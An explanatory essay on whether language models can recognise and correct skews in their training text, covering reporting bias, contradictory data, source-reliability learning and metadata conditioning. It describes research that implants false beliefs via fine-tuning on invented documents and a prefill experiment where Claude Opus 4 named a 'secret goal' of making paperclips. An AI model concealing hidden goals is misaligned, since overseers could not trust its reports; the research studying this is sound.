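# Can language models reason about and correct for skews in their own training data?

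## What is a skew in training data, and what would correcting it take?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by processing an enormous amount of it, including web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. That text is a lopsided sample of the world. People write often about murder and seldom about breathing, they write far more about some countries than others, and old articles stay online after they are out of date. A skew is a systematic difference between how often something appears in the training text and how often it is true or occurs in the world. A careful human reader can allow for a skew. Someone who reads about plane crashes all year can still work out that nearly every flight lands safely. It is much less clear whether a language model can do the same for its own training text.

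### How a belief gets into the weights

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, which uses most of the computing power, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that this stage used 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest model and about 22 trillion for four of the smaller ones. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it receives, such as a recipe or a forum argument.

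Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The K2-Horizon team used reinforcement learning, in which it had its largest model act in settings such as a search engine or a simulated user, scored the outcomes, and updated the weights to favour what had worked. Finally, the team fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can already simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, the assistant answers using much the same picture of the world that the model learned in pretraining.

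Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not that text reflects the world. If six in ten mentions of a fruit's colour are "green", the best next-token predictor gives "green" a 60% probability. But the same objective also rewards telling sources apart, because a tabloid and a table of mortality statistics continue differently and a model has to distinguish them to predict both well. The weights may therefore contain information that could help correct a skew, even when the model's default answer reproduces it.

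A model's weights hold no list of sentences marked true, so "belief" needs a working definition. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) treat a claim as deeply believed to the extent that the model uses it in tasks where it matters only indirectly, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 invented documents per false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model for things like code for a smart oven or a bakery's maintenance budget. The model mostly relied on the false claims, except those that flatly contradicted basic science or history. Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone, with no document in the prompt.

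### Kinds of skew

The best-studied skew is reporting bias, which arises because people write about the unusual and leave the obvious unsaid. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) reports that "murdered" appears 2.8 million times in about a trillion words of web text, "breathed" 725,000 and "hugged" 610,000. They explain that speakers skip what a listener can take for granted and pass on what a listener will find interesting. News coverage is skewed in the same way. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States with their coverage in three large outlets. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage.

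Some languages and regions also make up far more of the training text than others. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) describes the data behind the major proprietary models as mostly English and estimated to be mostly American, although the companies do not disclose the exact mix. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that, as a result, models do worse in languages other than English and in English dialects that are scarce on the open web.

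Text also becomes outdated. Gordon and Van Durme, writing during Barack Obama's presidency, noted that a large number of sentences online still described George Bush as president. They also cite a claim that was common but never true, that Obama was born in Kenya. Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, produced "the Sun may revolve around the Earth" 126 times and the reverse 327 times, so the true claim was more common in this case.

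Stereotypes link a trait to a group more strongly than the facts do. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) collects examples from other research, including predictions of hospitalisation, cost and treatment that shift with a patient's race. Stories about dangerous AI are another source of skew. Marks and colleagues started the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. It gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that particular goal, and attribute it to AI characters in the pretraining text.

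These skews persist as the text grows because each new page comes from writers with the same habits, whereas random errors such as typos average out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied this in models that handle both images and text. Captions rarely mention where things stand relative to each other; the team estimates that 0.1% of captions in LAION, a web-scale collection, do so usefully. More data did not teach the missing skills by default, and neither did larger models or captions translated from other languages. Captions written by language models had the same gaps, which is relevant to K2-Horizon because about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data are synthetic. Instructing annotators to record what people normally leave out did help. These findings concern skills such as counting and spatial reasoning, and may not carry over to every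 fact. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that very large text-only models overcame some reporting bias about colour, though if scale helps there, it cannot be by averaging out the bias.

### The arithmetic of a correction

Let p(x) be the true frequency of an event x, and s(x) the rate at which people write about x when it occurs. The share of the text that goes to x, call it q(x), is then proportional to s(x)p(x):

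q(x) = s(x)p(x) / Σ s(y)p(y)

where the sum runs over all the alternatives y. To get back to the world, divide by the selection rate and rescale so that the results add up to one:

p(x) = [q(x)/s(x)] / Σ [q(y)/s(y)]

The correction depends only on the ratios between selection rates, since doubling all of them doesn't change the result. If nobody ever writes x down, s(x) is zero, and the correction can't recover x because the data contains no examples of it.

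Bananas are the usual example. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of books. To use invented numbers, suppose a body of text mentions green bananas 60 times and yellow ones 40 times, and that people mention the colour of 30% of the green bananas they write about but only 2% of the yellow ones. Dividing the mentions by these rates gives 60/0.30 = 200 green bananas and 40/0.02 = 2,000 yellow ones, so about 91% are yellow, compared with 40% in the raw counts.

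More text would not have helped, because the estimate for green would still converge on 60%, and the true figure in the example is 9%. More text reduces only the sampling error, which is about five percentage points with 100 mentions and a twentieth of a point with a million.

Now take the selection rates away and keep only the counts. Every true mix of the two colours fits them, provided one assumes a suitable habit of mention:

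| True share of yellow bananas | How readily people mention yellow, relative to green | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 times as readily | 60 green, 40 yellow |
| 40% | equally | 60 green, 40 yellow |
| 91% | 1/15 as readily | 60 green, 40 yellow |
| 99% | about 1/150 as readily | 60 green, 40 yellow |

The counts alone cannot show which of these rows is correct. In work on causal inference, *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) proves more generally that selected data determine an average causal effect exactly when any two candidate populations with different effects would also differ somewhere in the available data. The rows of the table fail this condition because they differ on bananas but match in all the available data. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) works through a case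 that can be resolved only with unbiased external figures, such as those from a census. Assumptions can also help. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) defines a distribution as recoverable when the assumptions in a causal model make it possible to write the distribution in terms of the selected data and any available external data.

The simple formula covers true things that people report unevenly, but not false claims such as Obama's birth in Kenya, which has a true frequency of zero yet appears in plenty of text. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) used a fuller version for image captions. In that version, the probability of a mention is the chance that the thing is present times the chance that people mention it when present, plus the chance that it is absent times the chance that they mention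 it anyway. The paper's image classifier learned presence and mention as separate quantities from ordinary human captions, with no clean labels, and recognised things better than classifiers that treated the captions as accurate labels. To do this without being given s(x), it relied on the pictures, which bare counts lack, and on a starting assumption in training that mention and presence agree.

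### Where a model could learn the selection rate

Measuring a skew requires a count of real-world events that was made independently of the text. Gordon and Van Durme could compare 83 plane crashes in the United States in 2006 with 603,933 web mentions, and 4.3 million car crashes with 1.7 million mentions, because the Department of Transportation keeps a tally. That is about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and 0.4 per car crash, though these figures are rough because they compare one year's crashes with text from many years. A language model usually has no such tally available and would need to estimate s(x) less directly.

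Disagreement between sources is one sign of skew. A novel, a fruit grower's manual and a supermarket's stock list will mention green bananas at different rates, so at least one of them is skewed, though the difference doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because sources can share a skew. Our World in Data found that the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News gave each cause of death a similar share of coverage, and that these shares were far from each cause's actual share of deaths. A model that took agreement across the political spectrum as a sign of accuracy would greatly overestimate how many people terrorism kills.

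Some text describes the skew explicitly. According to the same article, terrorism's share of New York Times coverage is over 18,000 times its share of deaths, and homicide's is 43 times. Those ratios are selection rates, up to a constant, so any model pretrained on that article has explicit correction factors in its training data, though few topics have been studied this way.

General knowledge of the world can help correct a skew. Knext, a program that extracts knowledge from text, learned almost a million times that people may have eyes but fewer than 1,600 times that they may have a spleen. Later work on the program overrode these counts with a rule that nearly every member of a kind has that kind's body parts. Text also implies what is normal: "both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and nobody remarks that a tree had no branches unless trees usually have them. This approach is limited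 because people's knowledge can be skewed too. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), reporting bias also affects human learning, and what blind people believe about the usual colours of animals fits the poor colour information in what sighted people say.

Outside evidence is the most direct remedy. Paik and colleagues found that training on images as well as text reduced, but did not eliminate, the effect of reporting bias on what models learn about colour. A model with a search tool can look up a mortality table, but if it retrieves ten news articles instead, that evidence will be skewed by what journalists choose to cover.

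### Three abilities

Petty, Wegener and White (1998) argue in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* that to correct a bias, people must look for and find its source, have a theory of its direction and magnitude, and be willing and able to adjust by that theory. Thinking harder does not guarantee any of this, since careful thought can also be biased. To meet these requirements, a language model must be able to represent the origin of a belief, estimate the direction and size of the distortion, and make the correction change its behaviour. A model could have any one of these abilities without the others.

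To represent a belief's origin, a model must keep some trace of the source, or kind of source, it learned the belief from. Pretraining adjusts weights without explicitly recording sources, so whether a trace survives is an empirical question. Whether the model could reach that trace by introspection, or would only guess from what it has read about models, is another. Scholten and colleagues argue that language models use their samples accurately but have no mechanism for monitoring how the samples arose or for controlling their output accordingly. Their argument rests largely on how the systems work, and the example of the tabloid and the mortality table gives some reason to doubt it, because tracking sources can help a model predict text.

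Knowing where data came from isn't enough to estimate how distorted it is. A model might correctly represent that its picture of bananas comes from casual writing, yet have no basis for deciding whether to divide by two or by fifteen. Correcting with a wrong theory of the skew can also create a new bias. Petty and colleagues had students read a speech from a likable or a dislikable speaker, and asked some of them to disregard their feelings about the speaker. In one experiment, careful readers who weren't asked to do this showed no bias, while those who were asked found the dislikable speaker more persuasive. When the size of a skew is unknown, a model can at least lower its stated confidence, which is a question of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

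Even a good estimate of a skew may not change what the model does. Slocum and colleagues told their fine-tuned models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief in the implanted claims fell only slightly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law kept using that law in physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The training used tens of thousands of documents supporting one claim, which is more than most natural skews involve, and the warning did not name the false claim. These results therefore don't show how often models in ordinary use can recognise a claim as false but still act on it.

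## Do models copy the skews in their text or partly undo them?

Scholten and colleagues think that models mostly copy. They call a model's blindness to how its sample arose metacognitive myopia, a term from the psychology of human judgment. Monitoring, in their sense, means representing whatever bears on the reliability of one's own output, and control means using those representations to change the output. A model without them, they argue, in effect treats everything it trains on as true. They describe five symptoms:

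- Neglect of source validity: text from a bad source changes the weights just as text from a good source does.
- Susceptibility to repetition: ten copies of a news story count for more than one copy, although the extra nine add almost no information.
- Base rate neglect: a model learns from the answers people gave and not from the silences. Programmers who can't solve a problem rarely post "I don't know" on a forum, so models rarely give that answer either.
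- The lure of popularity: whatever people write about most tends to win comparisons. A model might rank Leonardo above Raphael only because there is more text about Leonardo.
- Confusion between levels of aggregation: a trend across a whole population can reverse inside every subgroup, and a model may apply the wrong one to an individual case.

Scholten and colleagues regard source neglect, repetition and base rate neglect as well documented. They present the lure of popularity and the confusion of levels as exploratory predictions, and give largely hypothetical examples of both.

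The thesis can be tested. If models cannot correct for how their training text came about, their answers should follow the frequencies in that text, and models that learn better should follow them more closely.

### Typical colours

Colour is a good test because researchers can measure text, people and models on the same short list of words. Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 basic colours. Of these, 198 have a single typical colour (such as carrots and spinach) and 115 can be any colour (such as shirts and cars). As reporting bias would predict, a colour word preceded the any-colour objects more often in Google's corpus of books, in about 20% of their mentions on average, compared with under 6% for the single-colour objects.

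The team then tested 14 text-only models of the time by checking which colour word best completed sentences such as "Most bananas are". Always choosing the colour that the books mention most for each object gave the right answer for 43.9% of the single-colour objects. The best model managed 42.9%, even though the team used whichever phrasing worked best for each object. These similar accuracy figures suggest that the models copy reporting bias, although later papers describe such models as amplifying it.

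In 2022 Liu and colleagues ran the same test on much larger models, up to Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Over all 521 objects, the counts scored 36.3%, and the best small models scored about the same. PaLM-540B reached 64.9% when the prompt included five worked examples. On the single-colour objects, where reporting bias should lower scores the most, it scored 80.8% and the largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3%. The table shows the five-example results for all objects. The GPT-3 sizes are estimates because OpenAI did not publish them.

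| | Most typical colour correct | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts | 36.3% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 43.8% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 58.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
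| PaLM, 540 billion | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

If a model only got better at learning the counts as it grew, its correlation with them (last column) would rise towards 1. GPT-3's correlation rises and then levels off, and PaLM's falls gradually from the start, while both models' agreement with people keeps rising. Liu and colleagues infer that small models have not learned the counts well, that somewhat larger ones fit them better, and that beyond a certain size further scale adds something other than a closer fit. The pattern is partly arithmetic. The counts and the human ratings correlate at only 0.44, so a model that ranked colours exactly as people do would also correlate with the counts at 0.44. Any model that gets close enough to human judgment therefore has to move away from the counts. PaLM-540B's correlation with the counts was still 0.60, so it had moved only part of the way towards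 0.44.

The examples in the prompt mattered a great deal. Without them PaLM-540B scored 42.6%, and its answers tracked the counts (0.66) much more closely than they tracked people (0.46). A single example raised its accuracy to 63.9%. One example can't teach a model the colours of hundreds of other objects, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the weights. PaLM's default was closer to copying, and it took a small hint about the task to get the better answer out. (T5, another Google model in the study, gained nothing from examples.)

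Liu and colleagues suggest some other explanations but don't test them. The book counts cover only a colour word right next to the object, whereas a large model learns from much longer passages and may have memorised one that gives the typical colour. Or it may have learned how people use "most", since they often write "green bananas" but hardly ever write that most bananas are green. The models' training text also differs from Google Books, though the team doubts that this difference could raise accuracy to 80%.

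If the models had memorised passages that resemble the prompt, the result would be much less interesting, because they would still be copying, just from better sentences. The explanation based on the word "most" barely conflicts with the view that models partly undo the skew. In terms of the selection formula, writers mention yellow at a low rate in passing remarks and at a much higher rate in statements about what is normal. A model that separates these two kinds of sentence has partly corrected the skew by finding a less skewed sample within the skewed one.

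The models also made this correction without writing out any reasoning or receiving a hint that text about bananas is skewed. The researchers measured the probability of each colour word after a fixed sentence. The result counts against the prediction that output follows raw frequency, but not against the claim that models lack monitoring, since a model could get bananas right without representing that its text was skewed. That kind of success depends on the text containing a less skewed sample somewhere, and for many topics it may not.

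Frequency still affects more recent models, at least the smaller ones. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examined four Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters. When the gap in training frequency widened by one standard deviation, the odds of a colour bias rose by a factor of 5.7 to 9.3, depending on the model. Yet the gap predicted individual cases poorly, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports a similar dependence in a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models tended to give whichever answer frequency favoured, right or wrong. Fine-tuning them on this kind of task strengthened the dependence.

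### Obvious things that nobody writes down

In one respect, events are a harder case than colours, since people do sometimes mention that bananas are yellow. *Event knowledge in large language models* tested five models, the newest from 2023, on pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. When one sentence described an impossible event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models gave the possible one a higher probability in 93% to 98% of pairs. When one event was unlikely but still possible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the models favoured the likelier one in only 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people.

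Reporting bias would produce this pattern. Nobody reports that a laptop bought a teacher, because it doesn't happen, but a boy tutoring his nanny is unusual enough to report. Another possible cause is that the nanny pairs were harder to begin with, since human raters also saw a much smaller difference in plausibility within them. Larger models did steadily better on these pairs, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, still did much worse than people.

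Even the good scores on impossible events are fragile. Both sentences in those pairs contained the same words, so word associations couldn't help a model choose between them. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used pairs whose words differed. Every model tested, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, did worse than chance under certain conditions. The models rated a brake more likely than an explorer to have given a car a parking ticket. Brakes and cars often appear together in text, and that association outweighed the fact that a brake can't give anyone a ticket.

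A sentence's probability reflects its wording as well as its plausibility, so a bad score here doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that models' internal representations reflect human judgments of how plausible an event is, so a model can represent the world more accurately than its word probabilities suggest.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found much the same gap in ordinary question answering. People have to bring their car to a car wash to get it cleaned, but they seldom write that down. The team gave 12 models everyday problems in which irrelevant details, often numbers, invite a calculation and distract from a requirement like this. The more distracting numbers a problem contained, the less often models avoided the trap, and they sometimes fell into it even after noticing it. In failures where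 a model had gone along with the misleading framing, removing that framing often elicited the missing fact. In those cases, the model had the fact despite reporting bias but didn't apply it.

Models that handle images as well as text have succeeded with colour, but not with everything else that captions omit. A plausible reason, offered by Kamath and colleagues, is that black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can work out a rare pairing from common parts. Scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" have no such visual feature in common. The team tested OpenCLIP, a family of open models that match pictures to captions, on captions containing "not". The models scored between 11% and 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the "not" and match the picture to the attribute the caption denied. Larger models did almost no better.

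The closed models in the same study date from 2024 and are well behind today's. Most scored above 90% on spatial relations, but the best reached only 65% on negation. Since their makers don't disclose the training data, outsiders can't tell whether these models overcame the skew or were trained on better captions. Of 100 captions written under the instructions for one widely used dataset, 2 contained a real negation. When Kamath and colleagues explicitly asked for such information, 52 did.

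Models can also fail in the opposite way, by relying too much on what is typical. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on synthetic images of familiar subjects, some with the usual number of a given part and some with the number changed. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people remained almost perfectly accurate. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual number, because the models' knowledge of what is normal overrode what was in the picture. Warning the models that counts might be unusual, or letting them reason before answering, made them rely more on the image. The same strong sense of the typical case that helps models answer correctly about bananas despite the skew in their text can therefore make them misread an unusual picture.

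### When the text contradicts itself

The text discussed so far has been true but lopsided. Training text also contains contradictory claims, and a model then has to favour one of them. If it only copies, it should favour the more frequent claim, whether or not that claim is true.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models trained from scratch. The main corpus held 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct answer with the total probability of every error that the corpus generator could have produced. On that measure, a model that only matches frequencies gives the correct answer 50%. Comparing the correct answer with a single error would be misleading, because a model that gives half its probability to the correct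 answer and spreads the other half over ten errors would rank the correct answer above each error, even though correct and wrong answers are equally likely overall.

When the errors were random, the correct answer got 59% in a model of 86 million parameters. The simple comparison would have put the correct answer ahead in 87% of pairs, which greatly exaggerates the preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct answer got about 49%, or no preference. The pattern was the same in models of up to three billion parameters, where the correct answer got 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent false rule.

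The model then preferred whichever rule, true or false, appeared more often. It preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when that rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. Random errors had much less effect. With four of them for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the text.

Krestnikov also tested consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose, replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the true ones. In one exception to this pattern, models slightly preferred the correct answer over a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception and makes no claims about commercial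 models.

If these results carry over to larger models, those models will probably correct skews poorly, because stale facts and popular myths are much more like the single false rule than like random mistakes.

A model in use has usually learned the truth before it is trained on a falsehood, which gives it some protection. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts, varying the share that was false. With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. This was less than half, presumably because they had already learned the truth in pretraining. With 90% or more, the rate passed 55% at every size. The largest model reached the highest rate, about 64%, so size gave no protection. Repetition in pretraining apparently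 gave none either, since concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones.

A model trained on two conflicting versions of a fact may retain traces of both, even when it gives only one answer. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as their university. They compared these with models trained on only one version, looking at the leading prediction at each layer of the network. In GPT-2 XL, confidence in that prediction rose steadily for both kinds of model until layer 40, near the end. After that, the model with clean data reached near certainty, while the one with conflicting data became uncertain again. The researchers suspect that separate circuits store the two versions.

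How far a model favours truth over what merely sounds true can also depend on when its training stops. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of OLMo 3, an open model, saved at many points during pretraining. They gave it examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then asked about surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and about common misconceptions. Performance rose and fell as training continued. Such swings can be very large, as an arithmetic test from the same study shows. Its worked examples have the answers 1, 2 and 3, so a model may continue the pattern with 4 instead of doing the sum. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed steady.

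Larger models were more stable, but their results varied in the same way on harder tasks. A single model's success or failure is therefore weak evidence. This is less of a concern for the colour results than for most, because accuracy rose with model size in three separate families.

In Krestnikov's corpora, true and false solutions had the same format and style, so a model had no cue for which kind of document it was reading. In real text, however, false claims cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) checked this using news articles where annotators had marked events that certainly did or did not happen. About 2% of the event mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions were distributed at random. The effect is small in absolute terms, but a model that gives false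 claims a higher probability after the first one will predict the rest of the text better, so pretraining rewards tracking truth as well as telling sources apart.

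## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

A reader who has caught a website in several mistakes trusts its next claim less, even before checking it. For a language model to do the same, training on text from a source would have to change how much the model later learns from that source. Scholten and colleagues list neglect of source validity among the well-documented symptoms of metacognitive myopia, so evidence of such a change would count against their claim.

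In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found implicit meta-learning in language models. This means that a model learns, from ordinary training, to absorb more from text that looks like it comes from a useful source. It is "meta" because the model learns how to learn, and "implicit" because nobody designed the training to produce it. Absorbing a statement means treating it as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that has absorbed "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will answer "Rome" when asked which city to visit to see the tower.

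### Two tags and 4,000 famous people

The team started with the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open base model, and a database of 4,000 famous people. They wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality, then replaced every name with a random alias. Cleopatra might become "xyz", and a training document might pair a question about what xyz did with the answer "queen".

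Other documents contained definitions, each with a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand. One tag always came before definitions that agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and the other always came before definitions that disagreed. For example, a document with the second tag might define abc as Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. Definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

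In stage one, the model trained on definitions with both tags and on the questions and answers. Compared with having no definition for an alias, true definitions made the model more accurate on held-out questions, and false definitions made it slightly less accurate. The model had therefore learned some of the false definitions too, even though they contradicted the answers it was training on.

In stage two, the team trained the model only on definitions of new aliases for new people. These definitions carried the same two tags, but this time all of them were true. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well. Yet it did better on questions about new aliases whose definitions carried the tag that had been reliable in stage one. The difference was small but statistically significant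 across 20 random seeds, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people.

The effect first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and grew with size. Larger models may show it more strongly because they have learned more history, rather than because they are better at tracking sources. A model can detect that a definition is false only if it has learned, for example, that Socrates never lived in the UK. The team also found the effect in other language models, in a small one trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier, so it doesn't depend on pretraining or even on text.

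When the team asked directly for the name behind an alias, the effect appeared only if the name had come last in the definition. This fits the reversal curse, an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". This kind of source learning may therefore be unreliable in ordinary prose, where word order varies.

The team also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag came before true definitions half the time, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed whichever definitions matched the answers it trained on. As the tags became more informative, the model absorbed definitions with the good tag increasingly more than those with the bad one. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, even though its training answers contradicted the false ones.

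On the direct question about names, the results look more like learned distrust of the unreliable tag than learned trust in the reliable one. Stage two also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen, and the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. If it had learned to trust the reliable tag, which had never come before a false definition, it should have done better with that tag than with the new one. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags must still come from stage one, since both were otherwise just random strings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why the model did better with the new tag, and when they merged the two stages into one, it did better with the reliable tag.

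*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a related experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included a description with no outlet attached, which agreed with one of the two. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. It gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when the unattributed descriptions had all agreed with TechNews, 92% when three-quarters had, and 60% when half had. This test only required the model to recall a description. When the researchers tried to get it to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive.

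### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two possible, compatible mechanisms. One is gradient alignment. A training example's gradient shows the direction in which the example pushes the weights. Training on small batches tends to lead to weights at which different examples push in similar directions. In stage one, a true definition and the answers about its alias can push the same way without harm, but a false definition and its answers conflict. The model may therefore finish stage one with weights at which a definition with the good tag pushes towards the matching answers, even if the model has never seen those answers.

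The team measured this with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

alignment = average of cos(gradient of a definition, gradient of a question and answer about the same alias)

It calculated the average alignment for the stage-two people before the model had trained on any of their definitions, and alignment was already higher for the good tag. Larger batches should weaken the tendency, and they did weaken the effect, which nearly vanished when a batch held almost the whole dataset. But accuracy also fell across the board, so the batch experiment is inconclusive.

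The other proposed mechanism is selective retrieval. On this account, the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and in stage one it learns to use those with the good tag because they help it answer questions. It stores new definitions near old ones with the same tag, so it also uses the new definitions with the good tag more.

To test this, the team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify which tag had come with an alias's definition from the model's internal activations as it processed a question about that alias. The probe failed for the usual word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. A failed probe is only some evidence that information is missing, but it suggests that the model wasn't checking the tag when it answered. The result is still consistent with a version of selective retrieval in which the model retrieves only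 from where it stored the well-tagged definitions and otherwise gets noise.

If that is right, a source can affect how much a model learns without the model keeping a record of which beliefs came from that source. If the source later turned out to be unreliable, the model would have no record to help it find and correct those beliefs, even though it had weighed them sensibly when it learned them.

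*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets implicit meta-learning as inference to the best explanation, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that would explain why other text agrees with it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar reading, in which the tags come to mean "this is true" and "this is false". They find it insightful but doubt that anyone could have used it to predict the result. When they used the words "is" and "is not" as tags, the model learned the "is" definitions better as measured by direct questions about names, but not by questions about facts such as where the person lived.

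### Web addresses as source labels

Real web pages don't come with reliability tags, but they do have addresses, which many pretraining datasets record and developers usually discard before training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address back, before the text of each page. Their example is Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who appears online both in biographies and in jokes about how Tim doesn't cook any more. Seeing the site's address first can help the model predict which kind of text will follow.

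The team placed the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training. The model could use the address to predict the document, but it didn't have to predict the address. For the last 10%, the team left the addresses out so the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A model trained without addresses scored 55.7% after the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Adding the addresses therefore reduced the data needed by a third, although the team ran each experiment only once.

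Knowing which documents belong together was apparently enough to produce the improvement, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned which sites to trust. The average score was 56.7% when the team replaced each address with a random string, and 56.6% when it used short topic labels written by another model. Of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, comes closest to testing whether the model learned which sites to trust. The model trained with addresses scored 38.5% on it and the ordinary model 35.2%, but the ordinary model reached 37.8% just by training on more data.

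Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may organise its knowledge better without learning which groups are good. The random strings don't show which explanation is right, because Krasheninnikov's tags were also random strings, and the model still learned their value from the data.

Adding a web address to the prompt can also change how the finished model performs. With no examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% on a test of common sense. Adding the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, lowered the score to 53.6%, and adding that of Fact Monster, a trivia site, raised it to 60.9%. Invented addresses that sounded like quiz sites also helped. These sites had no track record, so the model must have been responding to the kind of text their names suggested rather than to their reliability.

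### Which labels help?

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses with other labels, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on educational web pages. They mixed labelled and unlabelled text throughout training. With full addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format gave no clear benefit. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues had reported, possibly because the two studies used different data, models and evaluation software.

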